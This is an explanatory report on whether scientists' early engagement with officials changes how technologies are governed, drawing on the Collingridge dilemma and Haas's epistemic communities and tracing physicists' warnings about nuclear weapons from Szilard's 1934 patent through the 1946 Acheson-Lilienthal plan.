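# Whether early engagement between scientists and regulators changes how technologies are governed

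## What would it mean for scientists' early engagement to change an outcome?

Scientists have often warned governments that a technology might do serious harm before anyone had seen that harm on a large scale. Some of these warnings led to meetings with officials, and some of the meetings came before laws, treaties or safety codes. People disagree about whether the meetings caused the rules, and the dispute matters to researchers deciding whether to spend time briefing officials.

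Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about uranium, the 1975 meeting on genetic engineering at Asilomar in California and the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer are the usual evidence that scientists can steer a technology. Sceptics answer that governments and companies had their own reasons to act in these cases. On genetic engineering, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies manage the dangers of innovation, allows for two opposite readings. One is that experts assessed the danger responsibly and then let the research proceed under tighter laboratory rules. The other is that they knew so little that the assessment was a ritual, and the world was lucky. Both readings fit the later history, in which no catastrophe occurred.

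### Terms

An early warning is a public or private statement by scientists that a technology may do serious harm, made before the harm is widespread or proven. Engagement means direct dealings between scientists and officials who can make or apply rules, through letters, briefings, advisory committees or joint drafting. A chemist who publishes an alarming article has given a warning, and she engages if she then serves on a ministry's committee. A regulator is any public body that can set binding rules for a technology or fund it, including legislatures, heads of government and treaty conferences as well as agencies.

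The outcome is what happens to the rules, to the conduct they govern and to the harm itself. Scientists' early engagement changed the outcome if things would have gone differently had they engaged later or not at all. For example, if scientists brought about a rule in two years that would otherwise have taken twelve, they changed the outcome, and for a pollutant that builds up, those ten years may be most of what matters. Engagement can also make the outcome worse.

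### Five levels of influence

Scientists can have influence at five levels, from lowest to highest: officials pay attention to their warning, they gain a place in the talks, their advice changes the text of a rule, people comply with the rule, and some harm is prevented. Many claims about scientists' influence use evidence from one level to support a conclusion about another.

Decision makers can pay attention to a problem without acting on it. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, observes that they may use data on the gravity of a problem to justify waiting and watching, which leaves the responsibility to somebody else later. *New human rights issues* makes a similar point about campaigning in other fields, cautioning that international attention and even new norms "in no way guarantee" a solution, and that publicity can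 backfire on the group it was meant to help.

Scientists who join the talks may also have less influence than they appear to. Haas notes that leaders sometimes consult experts to legitimate a policy they have already chosen. The experts then work out the details and share the blame if things go badly, though Haas adds that they sometimes pull the policy towards goals of their own. In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, an essay on two episodes of radioactive contamination, Waldman (2026) argues that institutions always filter expert advice, and that the experts in the room are those who won a political struggle to be there. If those experts depend on the industry in question, their access can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates.

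Good advice can shape a law that then fails to bind anyone. Lawmakers often regulate a category, such as nanotechnology or artificial intelligence, that covers many different activities. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the resulting boundaries as clumsy and says small technical advances easily get around them, as researchers' advances did with legislative attempts to ban cloning.

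Even full compliance may avoid less harm than the drafters expected. When cars burn less fuel per mile, each mile costs less and people drive more. According to the same article, this extra driving can undo up to a third of the saving. Complying with a rule against a danger that does not exist avoids no harm. Avoided harm, the top level, is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen. For systems that fail rarely but badly, a few decades without deaths are weak evidence that the rules kept people safe.

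The levels don't have to come in order, either. A company may drop a product after reading a warning, which reduces harm even though no regulator was involved and no rule exists.

### Why the timing matters

The case for early engagement relies on the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society could still control it but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

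The effects of a young technology are hard to predict because it is still changing, and many appear only once people have bought it, built around it and changed their habits. By then, the technology is hard to change because owners, workers and users would lose if it were abandoned. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and his analysis of energy planning describes one way it happens. Planners forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to be safe. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast appears to have been right. Each round makes expanding the existing system look safer than switching to anything else.

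Collingridge's remedy relied little on foresight. He argued that because people will misjudge technologies, they should prefer those whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, a quality he called corrigibility. They should keep several technical options available and be wary of technologies with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs or specialised infrastructure. If he was right, scientists who engage early can do some good without predicting the harm correctly, provided they persuade officials to keep their decisions reversible. He would not have relied on scientists to do this, because he thought scientific experts unduly optimistic, too technical in outlook and too close to the large organisations that commission their work.

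In its strongest form, the dilemma implies that control is impossible, which experience has refuted. *Social Control of Technological Risks* proposes separating the two conditions, knowledge and control, and assessing each one case by case. A new product may cause harm in a familiar way, such as through smoke or toxic waste, in which case regulators know enough early on. When the danger lies in the research itself, knowledge may be very poor but control unusually strong, because public bodies fund much of the work and can attach conditions or impose a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt), and because the researchers form a small community whose members know one another. The difficult cases include those in which scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already widely used, because honest scientific doubt and commercial resistance then occur together and are hard to tell apart.

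So success in one field is a poor guide to another unless the two fields are alike in both respects. Halting a few experiments in publicly funded laboratories is a much smaller demand than withdrawing a product from millions of homes.

### When officials listen to experts

Collingridge treated early ignorance as the obstacle to control, while Haas treats it as an opportunity for experts to influence policy. When officials do not understand a problem, they may not know what their country's interest is, and they turn to people who can explain the problem's causes and effects.

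The people in question form what Haas calls an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge;
- a common policy project.

Economists as a whole are a profession, while the followers of one school of development economics who press for a particular set of policies could be an epistemic community. An interest group may want the same rule as an epistemic community, but Haas expects only the epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if its members find that the evidence undermines their causal beliefs. That is a demanding standard, and whether a given group of scientists meets it needs to be checked case by case.

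Haas expects such a community to matter most under certain conditions. The main one is uncertainty, which officials often admit only after a crisis or shock. The community should also have more influence where a state is regulating something for the first time and its officials hold no firm views. The experts need to agree, because politics tends to settle the issue when they split into camps. They also need posts inside ministries, agencies or international secretariats, since outside advice loses influence once the crisis has passed. Even then, the distribution of power between states limits their influence, so experts may shape the form of a policy while the strongest governments decide how far it goes.

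He summarized earlier studies as finding that scientists had "only slight and transitory influence" on American policy and regulation, and he did not claim that they usually prevail. His theory also does not address whether the experts are right. A community can be influential and mistaken, which is another reason to distinguish changes in the text of rules from harm avoided.

Together, Collingridge and Haas suggest that early uncertainty may help scientists get a hearing and a seat but leave them without the evidence to justify a strict rule. By the time they have that evidence, they also have opponents. If so, early engagement should often reach the lower levels of influence but rarely the upper ones, except where control is cheap.

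### How a historian tests for influence

Haas describes the method as "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members and their beliefs, traces their dealings with officials over time, and looks for credible alternatives that the community's influence ruled out. The researcher then examines other explanations for what the officials did.

The easiest way to test whether scientists' advice changed a decision is to check which came first. Advice that arrived after the decision cannot have caused it, and a surprising number of claims can fail this test because governments often make decisions months before announcing them. Passing the test is only weak evidence of influence. Scientists tend to notice developments in their own field early, so their warnings will come before government action whether or not anyone in government reads them.

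Documents from the time are better evidence of scientists' influence than memoirs. A draft that changed after a briefing is strong evidence if a memorandum gives the briefing as the reason. A record of the option that officials had been about to adopt and then dropped is stronger still. Memoirs are less trustworthy because scientists have an interest in having mattered, and officials may credit the experts to make a decision look more respectable or to reduce their own blame for it.

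Even a complete paper trail can't show whether the same rule would have emerged without the scientists' advice. To test this, Haas recommends comparing countries and organisations where the experts were active with others where they were not, and comparing the periods before and after their activity. If states without active scientists adopted the same limits in the same years, there is less reason to credit the scientists. True comparisons are scarce because countries copy one another. Once a large state has acted on its scientists' advice, its neighbours no longer show what happens without advice.

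Something other than scientists' early engagement may have caused the outcome. A focusing event, which is sudden and visible, such as an accident or a discovery, may push an issue up the agenda. A company with a substitute to sell may welcome a ban on the older product. A government may fund or restrict a technology because it fears a foreign competitor, or an election may bring in a party that had already promised the rule. Any of these causes can produce the engagement as well as the rule, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of engagement. Officials who have decided to act seek out scientists, and the meeting then appears in the record shortly before the law, even though the decision came first.

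Scientists can still have influenced an outcome that had another cause. Haas points out that a research finding can itself be the shock once it reaches the news. Causes can also work together, as when an accident creates demand for a rule and the only workable draft is one that a committee of scientists wrote two years earlier. The useful question in that case is whether someone else would have had a similar draft ready.

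### The cases people remember

All these tests apply to cases that somebody chose to study, and that choice can mislead even when every history is accurate. Suppose that scientists issue 100 early warnings and that engagement follows 50 of them. Rules come after 20 of the warnings with engagement and 20 of those without it. The rate is 40 per cent in both groups, so engagement has no effect in this example.

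Suppose later writers retell 90 per cent of the cases in which engagement preceded a rule, because those make good stories, but only 20 per cent of each other kind of case.

| Invented figures | All cases | Remembered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, then a rule | 20 | 18 |
| Engagement, no rule | 30 | 6 |
| No engagement, then a rule | 20 | 4 |
| No engagement, no rule | 30 | 6 |

Among the remembered cases, rules followed 18 of the 24 warnings with engagement (75 per cent) and 4 of the 10 without it (40 per cent), so engagement seems nearly to double the chance of a rule. Someone who looked only at the remembered rules would be misled even more, because 18 of those 22 (about 82 per cent) involved engagement, when the true share is half.

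This distortion could just as easily make engagement look harmful. Suppose writers prefer stories of scientists who talked to officials in vain, and retell 90 per cent of those 30 cases and 20 per cent of the rest. Rules would then follow only 4 of the 31 remembered warnings that involved engagement, or 13 per cent. An admirer and a sceptic of engagement could honestly reach opposite conclusions from the cases they know.

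Researchers can correct for selective memory by starting from a list of warnings compiled without regard to their outcomes, and by counting the unremarkable ones. Even a complete list would leave the problem of officials who invite scientists only when they already intend to act. Engagement was unrelated to officials' intentions in the invented example, but it seldom is in real governments. Existing scholarship offers limited help with either problem. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on epistemic communities had kept to groups of scientists and to single cases. A well-documented single case can establish that advice entered a particular text, but not how many similar warnings, backed by similar meetings, had no effect.

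## Did physicists' warnings before Hiroshima change what governments did?

Physicists approached governments about nuclear weapons repeatedly between 1934 and 1945. At first they asked officials to take the idea seriously, then to fund research so that Germany would not get a bomb first. Near the end, some asked leaders to share control of the weapon and not to drop it on a city. These attempts had different aims and very different results, but popular accounts tend to merge them into the story of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who foresaw the bomb, helped start the work on it and then opposed its use.

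In 2015 Katja Grace investigated Szilard's part for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. She checked whether the familiar story was true and found it wrong on several points. MIRI's *New report*, which announced her 72-page study, lists five conclusions and cautions that they "have not been separately vetted".

### A patent for an unknown reaction

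*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces warnings about atomic explosives to well before Szilard's, starting in 1903, when the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. Nobody knew how to release atomic energy then. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, still said that anyone who claimed they could use it with existing knowledge was talking "moonshine".

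Szilard thought of a possible method that September (Bernstein, 1987, *Leo Szilard*). If a neutron could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would sustain itself. He patented this chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that he warned officials of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

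Historians disagree about why Szilard took out the patent. Weart treats it as an attempt to control what others did with Szilard's work. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted to attract military interest and money, and never expected a patent to stop the Germans (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). Grace left the question open and concluded that the patent achieved neither aim.

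The people who turned Szilard down had good reasons. His patent assumed a reaction that nobody had observed, and the mechanisms he had in mind would not have worked. Grace credits him with correctly predicting that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb, but an official in 1934 could not have told this prediction from the many bad ones. The patent got a little attention from the British government but no funding.

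### The campaign to withhold papers

In December 1938 chemists in Germany found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, a process soon called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, saw that this might be the reaction he had been looking for. That depended on how many neutrons each fission released. If two of them split other nuclei, the number of fissions would double at each step, and about 80 doublings would use up roughly half a kilogram of uranium. If fewer than one did on average, the reaction would die out.

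Szilard asked other physicists to keep secret whether fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who led the work at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, saying that a cable would follow if the New York physicists agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot-Curie's team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

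The Columbia group had just found the same thing. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia that month, and after his colleagues outvoted him, Fermi asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the group's papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so that the submission date secured their credit, but journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival team in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along despite doubting that the plan could work.

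Joliot-Curie refused, and Weart found several reasons in the French papers and recollections. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. His team hoped to develop nuclear power, which it thought much closer than a bomb, and might lose its funding if others published first. An American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington team already had the key result. As far as the French knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and Weart suggests that the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.

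On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments. Weart and Grace both argue that the paper set off several national programmes. Only the teams in Paris and New York were doing this experiment, so a pact between them would have delayed those programmes, though probably not by years, because the discovery of fission was public and newspapers were already writing about uranium bombs.

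After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing research on fission, but American journals continued to publish it. Szilard held back a paper he had written on reactor design and persuaded a few others to withhold their work too. In April 1940 he asked the American government's uranium committee to organise secrecy. An admiral at the meeting suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

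Physicists' warnings changed what governments did within months. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a paper from Berkeley describing the first step towards a new element, later called plutonium, that could fuel a bomb. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had recently joined a National Research Council committee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled American publication on fission. After a Berkeley team discovered plutonium that December, the *Physical Review* withheld the details until after the war (Inference, 2021).

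Szilard's campaign therefore led to a rule that people obeyed, although it was self-regulation and no government took part. The rule was easy to enforce because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. The war also made scientists more willing to accept it. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

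### What the silence did abroad

Withholding one measurement may have affected the German programme. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but the physicist leading the Columbia group finally asked him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, the rare heavy form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it.

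Weart thinks publishing the Columbia value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace, more cautiously, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the Germans, but that the delay may have mattered little because their programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Soviet physicists also drew conclusions from the lack of published fission research. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Aidinoff and Kaiser write that Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed the *Physical Review* was publishing fewer papers on fission. They took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible and pressed Moscow harder. Another physicist, Georgy Flerov, was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he looked through foreign journals and found no nuclear articles. According to Scientific Russia's short biography of Flerov, he concluded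 that the West was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

It is hard to say how much this mattered. Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, attributes this to pressure from his scientists and intelligence reports on the Anglo-American project. He would have received the intelligence whatever the journals printed. If the Americans had kept publishing, Soviet physicists would also have had their results, including the route to plutonium. The silence may have hastened the Soviet decision a little, but continued publication would probably have helped Soviet physicists more.

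### Einstein's letter and the British report

Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, drafted the most famous warning, a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. They needed Einstein because Roosevelt knew of him but not of Szilard, as The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* explains. The letter warned that uranium might make a bomb of enormous power and that Germany might be working on one. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, that the letter "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project", the American programme that built the bomb.

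Its immediate effect was an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, a long-serving government scientist. The committee approved an initial $6,000 for research and took months to pay it out, according to Zachary Lerangis's 2021 Palladium essay *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*. An army officer on the committee told Szilard that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good. The bomb eventually cost about $2 billion.

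Wellerstein doubts that the letter sped up the bomb's development. Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs already knew about fission, and the Navy was looking into it, so Wellerstein expects that another part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. By 1941 American officials had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that a bomb would take too much effort. Grace agrees that the letter led to the committee, and that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

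British research sped up work on the bomb. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Britain, calculated that it was possible to separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions easily, to make a bomb. The British government's MAUD committee reported in 1941 that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 and would be decisive in the war. Briggs received the report but did not pass it on.

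Accounts differ slightly on what happened next. Wellerstein writes that a British emissary came to find out what had happened to the report and convinced several American science administrators, above all Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research. Lerangis emphasises that Bush had disregarded an unofficial copy and went to Roosevelt only when the report reached him through official channels. Both agree that Bush took control of the research from Briggs's committee and that by late 1942 the government had decided to produce bombs.

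The Einstein letter therefore reached the two lowest levels of influence, gaining the president's attention and giving physicists a place on a weak committee. Wellerstein admits that his view of what would have happened without the letter is speculative, since the committee may have kept some scientists working on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

Physicists did influence the decision to build the bomb. The British MAUD report, written by scientists, is the clearest case before Hiroshima of scientific advice changing what a government did. Two of the people behind it were refugees with no official position. The committee told officials roughly how long a bomb would take to build, while Einstein had only been able to say that one might be possible.

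Comparing countries supports this reading. Aidinoff and Kaiser note that in 1939 scientists or officials in Germany, Japan, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all raised the military uses of fission with their governments or began to study them. Only one of the five had a bomb by 1945, so an early warning was not enough to produce one. Soviet physicists who wanted to build a bomb also met refusals. The physicist Victor Maslov asked for a military programme in his February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, despite strong criticism from leading scientists in Moscow.

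### The German programme

The fear behind these warnings had some basis. In April 1939 the German education ministry held a secret meeting on the military uses of fission, and the government banned uranium exports. The army's research group, known as the Uranium Club, first met on 16 September, two weeks into the war. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the army asked its physicists to study how to exploit atomic energy, and the physicist Kurt Diebner led the work.

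Germany never came close to a nuclear weapon. But American officials became confident that it was not building one only late in the war, when the invasion gave them access to German scientists and laboratories, as one contributor argues in Texas National Security Review's *Book review roundtable nuclear spies*. Szilard was right that a German project existed, but he overestimated how dangerous it would become. His worry was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1939. Still, the Allied bomb did not prevent a German one, so the advice to build it did not avert that harm.

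The programme also outlasted the reason for it. A military committee discussed the first target as early as May 1943 and favoured a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) cites a March 1945 note by General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, in which he wrote that he and the undersecretary of war had agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead". Groves also worried that stopping would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. This resembles the entrenchment that Collingridge described, and it developed within three years of the decision to produce bombs.

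### Bohr's attempt to share control

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned on a visit to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, that work on the bomb was well advanced. He foresaw a nuclear arms race once the Soviet Union also had the bomb. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before anyone used the weapon, so that the allies could begin to work out international control.

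Bohr put his idea to both leaders. Roosevelt was sympathetic in person, but Churchill angrily rejected it. In September the two men met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a short memorandum stating that the suggestion of informing the world about the project, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". They also agreed to have Bohr watched. McGowan quotes Churchill telling his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined".

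Bohr had as much access as any scientist could hope for, but it got him only attention. It may even have done harm, because Roosevelt and Churchill responded by putting their refusal in writing. They might have kept the bomb secret anyway, given Churchill's hostility to any cooperation with the Soviet Union. When Einstein suggested contacting leading scientists in other countries, Bohr declined because wartime security rules forbade it.

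### Advice against using the bomb

By the spring of 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, a branch of the Manhattan Project, had largely finished their main task and had time to discuss the bomb's consequences. In March, Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt warning that the bomb might weaken the long-term position of the United States, whose cities an enemy could attack with smuggled weapons. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April without opening the letter.

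Szilard then used acquaintances in Kansas City to reach President Truman, who sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. The meeting went badly. Szilard recalled that Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union "more manageable" in eastern Europe. Byrnes, quoted by Lerangis, wrote that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me". He also thought scientists should not discuss the matter with the Cabinet.

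A group of seven at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, then wrote the fullest case for restraint. The Franck Report, dated 11 June 1945, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States public support throughout the world, start an arms race and make an agreement to control nuclear weapons less likely. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first.

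The main decision had probably been made already. On 1 June the Interim Committee, a small group advising Truman on the bomb, had agreed that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible. According to Byers, historians believe that Truman decided the same day, and an entry in the war secretary's diary suggests that Truman had decided by 6 June. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, had told his senior staff that the committee existed but apparently not what it was going to advise. To change the outcome, the Franck group would have had to reverse a decision that its members did not know about.

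Compton also weakened their case. When he forwarded the report, he told the secretary of war that a scientific panel would review it within days, and wrongly claimed that it left out two important considerations. The panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Four days later the panel wrote that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", although Compton later reported that Lawrence had been reluctant to agree.

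Szilard tried once more on 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test, when he and 68 colleagues signed a petition to Truman. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* quotes the petition's warning that the United States would be "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The petition may never have reached Truman. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

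None of these attempts changed the decision. Byrnes gave Szilard a hearing, a panel quickly reviewed the Franck Report and disagreed with it, and the petition may not have been reviewed at all. Byers thinks the Franck group probably did not expect to succeed, and Szilard valued having scientists' moral opposition on record. That record was useful to later campaigners.

### Do only decision-makers matter?

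Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from these failures that "to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker" (quoted in Langosco 2022, *Linkpost*, a review of their case study). They argue that prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough, because an adviser who has all four still depends on the judgment of whoever holds power.

Bohr's story fits the thesis well. He was among the most famous scientists alive, he met both leaders, and he was right about the arms race. The thesis fits the MAUD report less well, because Frisch and Peierls made no policy decisions, yet their calculation led to a bomb. Burja and Lerangis concentrate on aims that the scientists failed to achieve, such as sparing Japanese cities and bringing the bomb under international control, so they say less about advice that worked. The problem of remembered cases arises again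 here, and this time it makes engagement look useless. Even without that problem, a single case could not show what happens in general, and advisers in other fields have sometimes succeeded.

The scientists also disagreed with one another. Haas expected experts to lose influence when they split into camps, and in June 1945 the government received opposing advice from the Franck group and four eminent physicists. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could do so without going against all of the physicists. Because the physicists never gave united advice on this question, the case can't show whether leaders would have ignored it.

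It was also not obvious that physicists should have the last word on diplomacy. They knew better than anyone whether a bomb would work, but predicting how the Soviet Union would respond to an offer of shared control required political judgment, and Byrnes had some reason to think his was as good as Szilard's.

Szilard probably would not have persuaded Roosevelt if the president had lived to meet him, though the meeting might have gone better than the one with Byrnes. Seven months before his death, Roosevelt had signed the Hyde Park memorandum after listening sympathetically to Niels Bohr, a more famous physicist.

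Langosco accepts a weaker version of the thesis, that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved well. Bush's career supports this. In 1940 he wanted a new agency for weapons research but had no power to create one. He gathered support in the military, Congress and the White House, then got Roosevelt's approval in under ten minutes. Lerangis contrasts Bush with Szilard, who had little political skill and never organised his colleagues effectively.

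### Why governments took the advice to build

Governments eventually took physicists' advice to build a bomb but rejected their advice to restrain its use. Either the content of the advice or the war could explain this, and comparing the physicists' attempts helps a little to separate the two explanations.

| Year | What physicists asked for | Who would give something up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
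| 1934 | Interest in a chain reaction | Government: a small budget | A secret patent, no funding |
| 1939 | American support for uranium research | Government: a small budget | A committee and $6,000 |
| 1939–40 | Secrecy about fission results | Scientists: credit and openness | Failure, then American censorship |
| 1941 | A full effort to build the bomb | Government: a very large budget | Approval |
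| 1944 | Openness with the Soviet Union | Britain and the US: their secret | A written refusal |
| 1945 | No surprise attack on a city | The US: a military and political advantage | Rejection |

For about seven years, officials rejected advice to build a bomb or gave it very little support. They accepted it only when a major war was under way and a committee could estimate when a bomb might be ready. Restraint sometimes succeeded too. Physicists imposed secrecy on themselves in 1940 because it kept information from an enemy, and it required the government to give up nothing. The advice that failed in 1944 and 1945 would have required leaders to give up an advantage over a rival in return for an agreement that might never come.

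The war made restraint harder because it raised the value of the advantage leaders would have had to give up and kept the scientists from organising. The army ordered the younger scientists in Chicago to meet only in twos and threes, and the government classified the Franck Report top secret. *Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists*, a thesis on the Chicago group, finds that its members had no formal way to get their grievances to decision-makers in Washington.

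Bush's experience suggests that the content of the warnings mattered more than these barriers. He had the president's trust and access to every official channel. Wellerstein told Grace that Bush also lobbied the secretary of war very hard during the war for international control, under which the United States would have given up its bombs. Bush had won approval to build the bomb in a single meeting, but he had no such success in limiting it.

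This evidence comes from a few decisions, mostly by two governments, and physicists urged restraint only late, when the bomb was nearly ready. Nobody asked for international control in 1939, or could have done so publicly before August 1945. A fairer test came after Japan surrendered, when scientists could campaign openly and American officials proposed international control in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946.

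## Did scientists shape the control of nuclear weapons after 1945?

Within weeks of Hiroshima, physicists from the secret wartime laboratories were giving interviews and calling on senators. Over the next 27 years, scientists took part in four main disputes, which concerned the American law on atomic energy, international control of the bomb, nuclear testing, and missile defences. Their admirers usually say that scientists gained influence slowly, as some took government posts. Sceptics reply that states signed agreements only once their interests had converged, regardless of what scientists had told them.

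### The law on atomic energy

In October 1945 Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which the army backed. It would have let serving officers run atomic energy in peacetime and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Bush and Oppenheimer supported it, as did James Conant, a chemist who had helped Bush run wartime research. Most of the less senior atomic scientists opposed it. Thirty-odd scientists went to Washington that autumn, according to a historian quoted in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951. They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, and backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge.

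The House committee in charge of the May-Johnson bill had planned a single day of hearings, but reopened them after the scientists protested. This is good evidence that the scientists had influence, because Congress had been about to take up the army's bill with almost no debate. They had help from Truman's budget officials, who disliked the bill because it gave the president little power over the new commission. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring revived support for military control. Groves may have leaked the story, though some historians suspect the FBI. McMahon's bill still passed, with an amendment that gave the armed forces a committee to follow the commission's military work, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act in August.

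The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, who took over the wartime laboratories and factories in January 1947. Their main work was still making bombs, and the Act did not require them to make fewer. The combined American and Soviet stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Members of the Federation had wanted research to be open again, but the Act created a civilian agency with stricter rules on information than American science had ever known in peacetime. As Aidinoff and Kaiser explain in Issues in Science and Technology, the Act made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning classified from the start unless an official released them. It also gave the government a monopoly on the materials that fuel bombs and reactors, which kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress amended the law in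 1954. The secrecy rules damaged relations with Britain, which had contributed scientists to the wartime project.

The campaign also took up time. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judged that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into civilian control than into examining their government's plans for international control. The campaign also widened the split between the senior scientists and the rest, at a time when a united opinion on international control might have been useful.

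### Oppenheimer's plan and Baruch's changes

While his colleagues lobbied Congress, Oppenheimer had the chance to write foreign policy. Public pressure had led Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. The American government still had no detailed proposal, so in January 1946 Byrnes, now secretary of state, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power authority, to produce one. They appointed a board of consultants that included Oppenheimer. The others knew little about atomic energy, so he taught them the physics and then drafted most of the report.

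The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished in March 1946, assumed that inspection would not be enough. A state that owned uranium and reactors could switch from power to weapons, and inspectors would have to catch it in time. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. The Authority would do weapons research so that its staff would know what to look for. It would spread its plants among countries so that no single state could seize most of them if the arrangement collapsed. National governments could keep safer reactors under licence, and the United States would hand over its facilities in stages. Los Alamos National Laboratory, in its history of the plan, points out that enforcement depended on openness and on cooperation between Washington and Moscow, and that violators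 would face no immediate punishment.

Much of this relied on a technical idea called denaturing, which was the weakest part of the plan. Oppenheimer, who had made the plan possible, suggested mixing reactor fuel with another isotope (a form of the same element with a different mass) that would spoil it for bombs and that nobody could remove chemically. The safer reactors could then stay in national hands. The report admitted that a determined state might find a way round this. Other scientists, and Groves, criticised the idea soon after publication, and later experience has not borne it out.

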